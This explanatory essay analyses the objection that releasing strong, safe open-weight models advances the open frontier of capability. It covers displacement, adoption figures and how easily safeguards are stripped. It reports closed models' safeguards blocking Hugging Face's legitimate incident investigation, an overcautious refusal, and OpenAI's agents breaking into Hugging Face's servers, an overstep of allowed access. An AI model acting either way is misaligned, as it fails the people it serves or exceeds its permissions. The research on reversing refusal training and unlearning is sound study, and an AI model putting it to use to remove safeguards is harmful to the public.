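# The objection that releasing competitive safe open models advances the open frontier

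## The case for strong safe open models, and the objection to it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Some people concerned with AI safety want careful developers to publish such models, and to make them good enough that users choose them over less safe ones. The objection is that a better open model also gives more capability to people who intend harm, because they can remove its protections and keep the capability. The dispute became practical in 2026, when most of the capable open-weight models came from Chinese companies and several American writers wanted the United States to release stronger and safer ones in response.

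### Weights, and what publishing them allows

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model can handle language, code or images. Models have billions of weights, and the largest have trillions. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion, according to *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe* (2026), a Wall Street Journal op-ed reprinted in the Hindustan Times. Anyone who has a model's weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

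Most leading developers keep that file private and sell access to a service. Users send requests over the internet to the developer's servers, which run the model and return the answers. Shivam, in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* (2026), compares this to renting a car without permission to look at the engine. Because every request passes through its servers, the developer can monitor for malicious use, filter inputs and outputs, stop customers from retraining the model to unlock dangerous abilities, and suspend accounts, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*. Anthropic, for instance, banned and reported accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026)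 attributes the discovery of this misuse partly to Anthropic's closed system.

Developers already rely on such measures for their strongest models. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) records that several companies added safeguards, the training and filters that are supposed to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, to models they released in 2025. They did so because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

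Publishing the weights changes who is in charge. A company, a university or a private person can run the model on their own machines, examine how it behaves, train it further on their own data (fine-tuning) and keep using it after the developer has withdrawn it or changed its terms. Confidential data never has to leave the building. Sometimes the lack of a gatekeeper helps the defending side. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026, the company's staff asked closed models for help with the investigation. According to CBS News, the safeguards on those models mistook the work for an attack and blocked it, and Hugging Face turned to open-weight models instead. (Open-weight is a narrower term than open source, which would also require the developer to publish the training data and the method of training.)

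The developer of an open-weight model cannot correct or switch off the copies other people have downloaded, as it could overnight with a closed model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the core risks of open models to this loss of control over who has a model and how they use or alter it. Copies also spread quickly after release, as Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (2025) notes. If somebody discovers a dangerous ability in the model a month later, the developer can no longer take it back.

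This makes testing before release especially important, but there are few rules for it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, finds no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly, and proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. MacCarthy (2026) reports that the US federal government's voluntary safety review of AI models apparently does not cover open-weight models.

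### The open frontier as a maximum

The open frontier is the highest capability that any open-weight model has at a given date, overall or in one domain such as cyber. The closed frontier is the highest capability of any model that people can reach only through its developer's service. Because the open frontier is a maximum, it behaves differently from an average. In symbols:

F(t) = the largest value of c(m) among all open-weight models m released by date t

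where c(m) is the capability of model m in the domain of interest. A new release raises F only if its own c is greater than the current F. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on some test of cyber skill. A new open model that scores 55 leaves the frontier at 60, and so does one that scores exactly 60. A model that scores 65 moves it to 65. There it stays, whatever the developer later wishes, because nobody can recall the file. The open frontier can rise or stand still, but it has no practical way of falling.

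A prominent open model does not necessarily advance the open frontier. Meta released Muse Spark Open and called it the most capable open-weight model from the United States. But three Chinese models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8) scored higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well AI agents complete coding tasks, according to The Indian Express' *Meta's open-weight gambit points to AI's changing global play* (2026). On that measure, Meta's release did not raise the open frontier. One coding benchmark cannot show whether it did so in biology or persuasion, because a model that trails overall may still lead in a single domain.

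In this definition, c(m) has to mean what a capable person can get out of the model after modifying it. A model that refuses every request about malware would score near zero on a malware test as shipped, but that score would be little evidence of what it could do after retraining. The maximum also does not account for cost. A smaller model that runs on cheap hardware may be below the frontier and still give an ability to many people who could not afford to run the leading model.

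### The displacement proposal

Displacement means users move from a less safe open model to a safer one because the safer one suits them better. It doesn't require a ban or the cooperation of the less safe model's developer. It appeals especially to those who think Washington cannot stop Chinese companies from publishing weights and can only offer users an alternative they prefer.

Hedlin (2026) makes one version of this case in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, published in September by the policy outlet Tech Policy Press. He argues that closed American models cannot drive out Chinese ones by themselves, because open-weight models are often cheaper and because businesses and researchers want to adapt a model and keep their data on systems they control. If the United States stopped releasing open-weight models, he argues, Chinese models would spread further.

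Hedlin's main remedy is an advance market commitment, a promise to buy something that does not exist yet. The government would publish objective performance and safety criteria for frontier open-weight models and commit a fixed sum to American developers whose models meet them. It would pay on delivery and take no share in the companies. Hedlin thinks the sum has to run to tens of billions of dollars, because investors hesitate to fund a developer that gives its main product away. He would also have federal agencies prefer secure American open-weight models when they need to customise a model or host it themselves. And he suggests that the leading closed developers sell distillation rights to American open-weight developers. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so these sales would create a legal, paid route for the transfer the objection is about, from closed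 models to models that anyone can download.

Hedlin accepts that users can often remove present safeguards easily and that a downloaded model has no "kill switch". He hopes that better methods can remove dangerous cyber and biological capabilities from a model and produce guardrails that are hard to strip off. He thinks the United States is best placed to develop these methods because of its safety researchers and its estimated 75% share of the world's computing capacity. He favors sharing them with China, as American officials once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He also gives a diplomatic reason that does not depend on displacement. If both countries published frontier open-weight models, they would find it easier to agree on common safety standards, because each would be giving up something comparable.

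The second version is a bargain. The leading American developers have asked for an antitrust safe harbour, meaning legal protection for working together against security threats and the theft of their models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026), by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes granting it only to developers that publish strong open-weight versions of their models at regular, announced intervals. Each version would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. The schedule matters because American open releases have so far been voluntary and irregular, and a business cannot plan around a model that may never get a successor. Publication also lets many hosting companies offer the same model and compete on price, which is how the Chinese models became cheap and, by the memo's figures, widely used.

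In the memo's words, any such release must be "strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish". It must also not threaten existing firms' intellectual property. The Manhattan Institute argues that some models can meet these conditions, but concedes that the range of models that do may be narrow.

The danger threshold D is the capability level above which unrestricted access is expected to cause serious additional harm. If one score measured everything, a release with capability c would have to satisfy F < c < D, where F is the open frontier, and stay far enough below the developer's best closed model to protect its business. These limits make the zone narrow. Each new Chinese release raises F, while D moves only if society becomes better at defending itself. If F reaches D, the zone closes, and any model strong enough to lead the open field would be too dangerous to publish.

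One way around the objection is to release a model that leads in the capabilities customers want but stays weak in the dangerous ones. The Hindustan Times op-ed, which makes the boldest version of the proposal, takes this approach. It calls on the United States to build the most capable open-weight model in the world and remove the dangerous capabilities before release.

These proposals use "safer" in more than one sense. Much of the Manhattan Institute's evidence concerns harm to the people who use a model. It cites tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in which agents built on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked than agents built on American models. It also cites findings that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt touches on certain political subjects. An honest business that switches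 to a better model avoids those problems and has no reason to damage the safeguards. The same government tests also measured compliance with overtly malicious requests. Under common jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of these requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The objection concerns malicious users, particularly those willing to retrain the model, so it can leave the gains for honest users intact.

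These proposals are part of a wider dispute over open weights. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, and Anthropic declined to sign. The displacement proposal is more specific than opposition to a ban, because it involves releasing open models that outcompete others.

### The objection in five premises

Written out in full, the objection to a competitive safe release runs as follows.

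1. To displace less safe open models, a safe one must match or beat them.
2. Beating them raises the open frontier.
3. People can remove the safeguards from the new model while its capability stays.
4. The capability would not otherwise have been free to download so soon.
5. The harm of this earlier access outweighs the gain from safer use.

The conclusion that the developer should not release the model follows only if all five premises hold. The first four are factual, although premise 4 concerns a course of events that nobody gets to observe. Premise 5 is a judgment about how many small everyday harms balance a small chance of a catastrophe. That judgment needs factual estimates too, but measurement alone cannot settle it.

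Premise 1 is about what makes users choose a model, and advocates of displacement partly assume it when they call for models that beat the Chinese ones. It would be false if price, licence terms, size or trust could win enough users for a model somewhat below the best. A developer could then displace rival models without advancing the open frontier, and the objection would not apply to that release. The premise's wording also leaves a gap, because a model that only matches the best open rival does not advance the frontier. The argument therefore reaches premise 2 only if matching is not enough to win users, or if a model that is equal overall is better in some particular domain.

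Premise 2 is true by definition if "beating" open rivals means exceeding all of them in the capability under discussion. The empirical question is whether the abilities that attract users are also the ones that endanger other people. A model could lead in drafting contracts and know very little virology. Useful coding ability is harder to separate from dangerous ability, because the skill of repairing software is close to the skill of breaking into it. Where premise 2 fails, the release may change which model most people run, but the most dangerous model available for download in that domain stays the same. Premise 2 also fails for any capability the developer has truly removed before release, because no one can unlock it.

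Premise 3 is a technical claim. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), an essay that is neutral on open weights overall, says that a developer may train its model not to hack, but anyone can download the weights and train it to hack again. If safeguards can instead survive determined tampering, the open frontier could rise without a matching rise in what criminals can do. Hedlin's stronger guardrails are a bet on that outcome. The premise can also be partly wrong, for example if removing the safeguards takes money and skill that most would-be attackers lack, or if it damages the model.

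Premise 4 depends on counterfactual availability, which is what people could have obtained, and when, if the developer had withheld the model. One could deny the premise by arguing that the capability was already available in existing open models or other tools, so the release adds little (the added part is called marginal risk in the literature). One could also argue that a rival would soon have published something equally good. The number of months by which a release brings a capability forward is its advance. If the advance is zero, the release gives misusers nothing early. If it is two months or ten, premise 4 is true to that extent, and the advance becomes an input to premise 5. The advance is harder to estimate if the release changes rivals' timetables, for instance because they learn from the published model.

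Premises 1 and 4 are also in tension. People want displacement because strong, less safe rivals exist and keep improving. The stronger those rivals are, the more capable a safe model has to be to win their users, which supports premise 1. But stronger rivals are also more likely to reach the same capability soon on their own, which weakens premise 4. Anyone making the objection has to show that the safe model would be far enough ahead for the months to matter, in a field that the proposal describes as closely contested.

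If only premise 5 fails, the objection is right that the release would bring a capability forward and that some people would misuse it, but publishing would still be the better choice because so many users had moved to a safer model. Much then depends on how close the capability is to the danger threshold. If it is well below, a few months of earlier access may do very little harm. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, grants that open release has brought substantial net benefits for most software, but argues that for some highly capable models the risks may be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. In those cases, it says developers should not openly release the model, "at least not initially", which leaves room for publishing it later.

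## Whether a model must lead the open field to displace others

Premise 1 of the objection is that a safe model has to match or beat its open rivals to win their users. Premise 2 is that beating them raises the open frontier. Matching them has very different consequences from beating them, and a small example with invented scores shows why.

### Below, level and ahead

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 100 on some measure of capability and has weak safeguards. A careful developer is about to release a safer one.

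| Score of the safe release | Open frontier afterwards | What might happen to use |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | Stays at 100 | People who need the best result keep the old model. Others may move if the new one is cheaper, smaller or easier to trust. |
| 100 | Stays at 100 | Capability gives nobody a reason to switch, so price, licence and habit decide. |
| 110 | Rises to 110 | Many people have a reason to switch, at least until a rival passes 110. |

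The objection applies only to the release that scores 110. At 95 or 100, someone who strips out the safeguards gets no more capability than the old model offered. Releasing a model that scores 110 instead of 100 attracts more users, but it also lets anyone download a model ten points more capable. If nearly everyone picks the most capable model, the developer needs to score 110 to displace other models, and premise 1 is right. If most people choose for other reasons, the developer loses few users by stopping at 100.

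Real scores are less exact than these. A developer cannot know precisely how capable its own model, or a rival's, would be after a skilled person retrained it, so a release meant to match the open frontier may turn out to lead it. To be sure of staying below the frontier, a developer needs a margin, which in practice means aiming for a score closer to 95.

### Availability and use

None of these releases takes the old model away. Displacement changes what people run, and never what an attacker can obtain.

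The open frontier is a maximum, so a single model can set it, while safety in everyday use is more like an average over everything people do with their models. Suppose the old model leaves a serious security flaw in 10 of every 1,000 coding jobs and the safer one in 2. If 30% of the work moves to the safer model, the average falls from 10 to 7.6 (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2). If all the work moves, it falls to 2, but in both cases an attacker who prefers the old model can still use it.

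Displacing a model might inconvenience some attackers. Hosting companies have little reason to keep serving a model that few customers want, and when they drop it, people without suitable hardware lose an easy way to run it. But the weights are still in circulation, and a determined person can rent hardware.

A safe open-weight model's total number of users is a poor measure of displacement, because some of them may have come from closed models. If a business switches from a monitored closed service, the safe open model gains a user and no unsafe model loses one. Such moves are quite possible, because many developers use both open and closed models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes a developer survey, run with the research firm SlashData, in which 50% of respondents used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones.

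### What people choose on besides capability

Price seems to matter most. The Manhattan Institute says Chinese models win today largely on price, so a safe model that needs less computing per answer could undercut a more capable rival. But rivals can cut prices too. In October 2026, according to the business news site PYMNTS, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax answered new American open models with cheaper versions of their own models, and MiniMax claimed a 70% reduction in cost. Two months earlier, DeepSeek had raised its prices, which Mozilla calls the first rise in list prices for an open model.

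A model's size determines who can run it on their own machines. In late 2025, Alibaba's Qwen family had a very good model at almost every size up to 235 billion parameters, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*. Businesses often want a model for a series of simple tasks inside a larger process. They aren't looking for the highest score, and small Qwen models do these tasks well on cheap hardware. Airbnb's chief executive said his company relied heavily on Qwen because it was fast, cheap and good enough.

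According to the Manhattan Institute, 81% of Chinese open models with more than 20 billion parameters carry an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29% of American ones. These standard licences allow almost any commercial use. An American developer could offer the same terms without making its models more capable, and Meta has done so once. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model, under Apache 2.0. All its earlier open models had come with Meta's own Llama licence, as Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests and ranks models, pointed out.

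Developers also have to adapt a model and keep it running. When Mozilla and SlashData asked developers about their challenges, 27% named the cost of infrastructure or computing, 26% security, privacy or compliance, and 24% maintenance and updates. Only 17% named inadequate model performance, which tied with poor documentation for last among ten challenges. Developers who had given up on open models mostly cited operational problems, and Mozilla concludes that better tools would do more than better models to get open models into production. This evidence counts against premise 1, but its weight is limited because the respondents already had very capable open models to choose from, mostly Chinese. Developers satisfied with the leading model's performance might complain about one that was clearly behind it.

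Some organisations avoid Chinese models whatever their quality. Several people told Understanding AI that their employers had ruled out Chinese models for branding or compliance reasons. A weaker American model can easily win such customers, but this displaces hardly any Chinese models because these customers were not using them.

The Manhattan Institute wants to make a dependable release schedule a condition of its bargain. Such a schedule matters because users move on quickly, and a single good release, safe or not, may hold them for only a few months. The investor Tunguz found that token use on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, surges after new releases. (Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write.) DeepSeek was the early leader among open models there, but MiniMax and Kimi overtook it in late 2025 and early 2026, and later launches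 from several Chinese companies shifted the shares again.

### What the adoption figures count

Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, and American ones for 36.5%, according to a report by the platform that the Manhattan Institute cites. Qwen alone had 151,448 derivatives there (models that other people had adapted from it), 2.6 times as many as all of Meta's models combined.

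Download counts are a poor measure of how much people use a model. One downloaded copy can sit unused or serve thousands of customers, and an automated system can download the same file repeatedly. People who use an open model through a hosting company don't download it. Counts of derivatives are better evidence that people have built on a model, though they include abandoned experiments and omit derivatives that companies keep private. They also include versions whose safeguards somebody has deliberately removed.

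OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* sort models by the tokens that pass through OpenRouter's own interface, so they measure only part of actual use. The Manhattan Institute reports that Chinese open-weight models went from 1.2% of these tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% at their peaks in 2025, and that Chinese developers had more than 45% by April 2026. In August, eight of the ten most used models had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight, according to Mozilla. In the most recent week tracked as of 3 December, Chinese developers had 73% of the tokens and American developers 19%, according to a CNBC report relayed in UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*.

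OpenRouter's data omit usage of models that companies run on their own servers, which is one of the main reasons for wanting open weights. They also omit what customers buy directly from a developer or a cloud provider. Counting tokens also gives cheap models extra weight, because people use more tokens when the price falls sharply. According to UA.News, paid token volume on the platform grew 44-fold between early January and mid-November 2026 while spending grew 7.6-fold, so the average price of a token fell by 83%. These spending figures exclude free models and do not separate open-weight models from closed ones.

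Broader measures of AI use, however, favor American models. In an analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, American models accounted for more than 90% of the traffic to American and Chinese AI websites in August 2025, and 81% of app downloads in the third quarter of 2026. These figures mostly cover consumer products, and the best known of those are closed. They show that Chinese models have not taken over AI use in general, but they provide almost no evidence about which open-weight models people choose.

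All of these measures sort models by country, which is only a rough proxy for safety. The Manhattan Institute notes that some of the largest American open releases of 2026 are adaptations of Chinese models. A switch from Qwen to an American model built on Qwen would look like displacement in these figures even if the new model were no safer.

### American releases that did not lead

American developers released many open models in 2025. Understanding AI judged that none of those from OpenAI, IBM, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia or the Allen Institute for AI was as good as the best Chinese models. Even so, American models made up 36.5% of Hugging Face downloads in a period covering most of that year. Some of those downloads were of older, already familiar models, so the new releases account for only part of the share. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that people use only the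 leading model.

Muse Spark Open is a more recent test. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported in August that Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, and that Mark Zuckerberg presented the company's commitment to open models as a challenge to DeepSeek and Moonshot. Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model for coding and long tasks with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. The total count determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count largely determines how much computing each token takes.

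Meta claimed that its new model rivals leading Chinese models and in some cases outperforms them, according to The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition*. The only direct comparison with a clear result is on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where three Chinese models beat it. Mozilla's report, whose figures come mostly from the developers, gives Kimi K3 a score of 88.3 on that test, half a point below the closed GPT-5.6 Sol.

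The published version of Muse Spark also did not lead the open field on a broader index, unless it is stronger than the hosted version. Artificial Analysis scored the hosted Muse Spark 1.2 at 57 in August and listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 62 in early September. Mozilla's figures from the same week put the best open model two points behind Fable 5, at about 60. By then Meta had released a newer version, Muse Spark 1.3, and three days before Muse Spark Open it announced two closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full.

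That seems deliberate. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons but wants to continue offering good open alternatives, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. He expects developers in China to use the model and would welcome that. So Meta is already trying something close to what the example calls a 95. It is offering an open model that is behind both its own best model and the open frontier, with additional safety training, and hopes people will choose it anyway.

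It is too early to say whether they have. Meta lists more than half a dozen companies that host the model but gives no usage figures. The model's licence is more restrictive than Muse Glimmer's, and its commercial terms let many developers, but not all, use it for free.

Reports on two other American releases that October, from Nvidia and the AI company Reflection, include slightly more about customers. Businesses can run both companies' models on their own servers. PYMNTS reports that the finance company Ramp and the accounting firm EY are already tuning Nvidia's models for financial documents, and that Reflection launched with more than 40 partners, including AWS and Microsoft. Launch partners have agreed to offer or support a model, but their customers may not use it. Ramp and EY are better evidence because they are adapting the models. Nobody has reported whether they would otherwise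 have used a Chinese model, a closed one or an older Nvidia model.

The OpenRouter shares show no large shift away from Chinese models. The Chinese share was above 45% in April and 73% in early December, about seven weeks after Muse Spark Open came out. The two figures may come from different methods, and the Chinese share might have been even higher without the American releases. A customer who swapped a closed American model for an open American one would not change the Chinese share. But if these releases had displaced Chinese models on a large scale among developers who can switch easily, the change should have appeared first on OpenRouter.

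### A small model that matches a large one

The open frontier as defined so far takes no account of cost. A second version does:

F(t, b) = the largest value of c(m) among all open-weight models m released by date t that a person can run with budget b

The ordinary open frontier is the best score available with an unlimited budget. Suppose the leading open model scores 100 and needs a $300,000 server, while the best one that runs on a $10,000 machine scores 77. A developer then publishes a safe model that scores 100 on the $10,000 machine. The ordinary frontier doesn't move, but the frontier at a $10,000 budget rises by 23 points, and anyone who removes the safeguards gets the full gain. By the standard of premise 2, matching the leader is therefore harmless only with respect to people who could already run the leader.

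The scores and prices are invented, but real models show a similar gap. In September 2026, according to Mozilla, the best open model that fits on one server was ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor was 23 points below. Gaps between sizes can also be small. In late 2025, the Qwen model with 235 billion parameters scored 57 on the version of the index then in use, and a newer one with 80 billion scored 54 and needed about a third of the memory, according to Understanding AI.

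Muse Spark Open may be an example. Meta says it is the first model in its class to run on a desktop, using two Apple Mac Studios with a terabyte of memory between them. Its 816 billion parameters take up 816 gigabytes at one byte each, so they fit. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would need 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, which is too much for the same two machines. If Meta's claim is right, the release raised the frontier for someone with two expensive desktop computers, even though it did not raise the overall frontier on Terminal-Bench.

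How much that helps an attacker depends on the alternatives. Most people can already use a large open model cheaply through a hosting company. But a host can keep records and close accounts, while nobody monitors a model running at home. Well-funded groups gain almost nothing from a smaller model, since they could run the large one in private. The people who gain have modest means and a reason to hide, and how much their gain matters depends on whether the capability is dangerous.

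### Leading overall and trailing in cyber or biology

An overall score can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose the developer of the model that scored 110 kept most material about viruses and toxins out of its training data, so that it scores 40 in biology, while the old model scores 70. Customers still see the new model as the best general model available, but the open frontier in biology stays at 70. Premise 2 therefore fails in biology, the domain where the developer most wanted to avoid an advance.

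The model that scored 95 trails overall, but suppose it scores 75 in cyber, where the best open model so far scored 70. Releasing it would advance the open frontier in cyber by five points. A model that only matches the leader overall can also advance the frontier in a particular domain. Two models with the same average rarely have the same score in every domain, so the new one is likely to be ahead in at least one.

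Profiles this uneven are normal. In Mozilla's comparison with the leading closed models, Kimi K3 is first at building website interfaces, about level with them in terminal work, and well behind Claude Fable 5 in professional knowledge work. There is no reason to expect cyber and biology capabilities to follow the average any more closely. Biology is probably easier to hold back, since few customers need virology. A developer that sells a model for coding, as Meta does with Muse Spark Open, has a harder time keeping it weak in cyber.

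For this reason a developer has to check each dangerous domain separately. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, on an earlier closed model, treats chemical and biological risk and cybersecurity as separate domains. For Muse Spark Open, Meta says it tested for the most severe risks and that the model met its framework's thresholds for release. This is Meta's own assessment, and it doesn't address the question in premise 2. Meeting the thresholds means that Meta judged the model safe enough to publish, or roughly that it is below the danger threshold. A model can meet them whether or not it is better at cyber attacks than Kimi K3. To compare the two, testers would have to retrain both models to comply with harmful requests and give them the same tasks.

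A model could pass a test like Meta's and still advance the open frontier in cyber capabilities, at a level where the advance does little harm. It could also fail the test without advancing the frontier, if an equally dangerous model were already available.

### How far a developer can compete without leading

Premise 1 is too strong as a general claim. Many people choose an open-weight model because it is cheap, fits their hardware, has a licence their lawyers accept or comes from a company they trust. A developer can offer all of that without publishing the most capable model. For example, it can wait until a rival has published a model that scores 100, then release one that scores 95 or 100, provided it has checked the model's cyber and biology capabilities separately and looked at what the model makes possible on cheap hardware.

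A developer whose models always trail the leader loses out mainly on people who want the best available model for difficult work and switch whenever a better one appears. It will rarely win these users, but a developer that leads may not keep them for long either. Eight days after Muse Spark Open came out, Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's new Kimi K3.1 Pro fourth among all models and expected it to lead the open-weight field.

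The customers who are easiest to win without leading the open field contribute least to displacement, because many of them had already ruled out Chinese models. The proposal depends most on users who run a less safe model today but would accept a safer, slightly weaker one for a lower price or better support. The survey answers and the American share of downloads suggest that there are a fair number of these users, but no published figure tracks switches from less safe open models to safer ones. On present evidence, a developer that stays at or just below the open frontier can expect a real share of use but only modest displacement, probably less than if it led.

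## What remains of a safe model once its safeguards are removed

Premise 3 is that people can remove a new model's safeguards without removing its capability. Whether they can depends on what made the model safe. It may have learned to refuse harmful requests, its developer may have been supervising its use, or it may never have been able to do harmful tasks.

### Refusals, outside controls and missing capability

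Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It usually comes after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns language, facts and skills from a huge collection of text. Every downloaded copy has both the tendency to refuse and everything the model learned beforehand. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that anyone who has the weights can often reverse refusal training easily.

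A downloaded copy of a model comes without the controls that run on the developer's servers, such as monitoring and account bans. The developer can publish filters along with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can trivially disable them.

A model can also be safe in some domain because it lacks the capability to do harm there. It remains safe in this way after someone downloads it, because it has no hidden capability to unlock. An attacker would have to add the capability, which takes suitable data, computing and skill.

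Unlearning aims for the same result by training the model normally and then trying to erase the dangerous knowledge. So far this has worked more like training the model to refuse than like removing the knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that when outside teams attacked the best of these methods, the protection lasted only several hundred steps of hostile retraining, where each step is one small update to the weights.

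### Where the objection is strongest

The hypothetical release scored 110 when the best open model scored 100. If refusal training is all that makes it safe, it still scores about 110 without its refusals. In that case premise 3 is true, and an attacker gets the whole improvement.

The situation is different if the developer left most material on viruses and toxins out of the training data, so that the new model scores 40 in biology and the old one scores 70. An attacker would have to teach the new model enough biology to pass 70, and the same effort might have raised the old model's score too. The release therefore helps the attacker only if the new model scores higher after equal effort on both. That could happen, since a more capable general model may learn the missing subject faster.

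Most would-be attackers lack the skill to remove a model's refusals, but they don't need it if someone else removes them and shares the modified model. Casper and colleagues report that people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Likewise, if one competent group restores a model's missing knowledge and uploads the result, others don't have to repeat the work.

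### Leaving hazardous text out of pretraining

The most direct way to keep a model ignorant of a subject is to remove the relevant text before pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration that included the research group EleutherAI and the UK institute, is the most thorough public test of this on a language model. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered data and the others on data from which they had removed documents about biology that someone might misuse. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the last phase of training, a milder version sent flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as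 much computing as training.

They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about "biothreat proxy knowledge", their term for facts that are fairly harmless in themselves but related to dangerous work. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so they discarded questions that other models could get right from the answer options alone, and also used a harder format in which the model could not compare the options. In the harder format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

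The important test for premise 3 was hostile retraining, in which the researchers trained the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had left out, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Retraining on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, which matters because businesses routinely adapt open models to their own work.

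In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, since a model can learn from a short passage in an otherwise harmless text. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to keep the rest of biology. On medical text, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, only matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. The models trained on filtered data scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

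They also tested the old worry that a model has to know about a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it properly. Their token-filtered models responded better to refusal training on medical questions than the unfiltered model did. A developer can therefore use both filtering and refusal training, and the refusals will at least deter casual users.

Medicine and proxy questions are easier to study than weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, removed text about actual chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. This reduced the model's lead over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, so about two-thirds of the lead remained.

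### What it costs to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Someone able to run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, later estimated that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard would take less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues present the 10,000 steps as an attack their models substantially resisted, while Maiwald and colleagues, describing the same experiment, treat them as the number needed to recover the lost performance.

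The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text to train on, but the case for filtering rests mostly on attackers not having it. O'Brien and colleagues note that their proxy questions and documents come from a project that cost more than $200,000. They expect genuinely hazardous material to be even harder to assemble, because doing so takes rare expertise. That is plausible for novices, but a state or a well-staffed group might already have the material, and nobody has measured how good it has to be.

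Filtering training data gives little protection when the removed data is available. Maiwald and colleagues showed this with protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences instead of text. Developers typically publish these models with open weights. The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. The filtered models were worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins and about as good as the unfiltered ones on everything else. Retraining the filtered models on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 in the most expensive case.

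A newer method makes filtered knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also pushed the model away from medical knowledge at intervals during pretraining. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as they did when the text had only been filtered. If a factor of 20 carried over to the *Deep Ignorance* models, which nobody has tested, the computing would still cost under $2,000, and finding 20 times as much hazardous text would be the larger obstacle.

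Filtering also cannot stop a model from using information that a user gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, their filtered models did well on the biology questions. A person who already has the right passage may not need much help from a model, so this weakness could be less serious than it looks. It would be more serious if a filtered model could search the literature and combine what it found as well as an unfiltered one. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the same is true of models, but they know of no direct test on large ones.

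### Modules that a developer can delete

Anthropic describes filtering as a blunt instrument because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. A developer that wants to sell virology help to vetted laboratories and publish a version without that capability would have to train two models. This makes filtering a poor fit for a company that hopes to release open weights alongside a stronger paid service.

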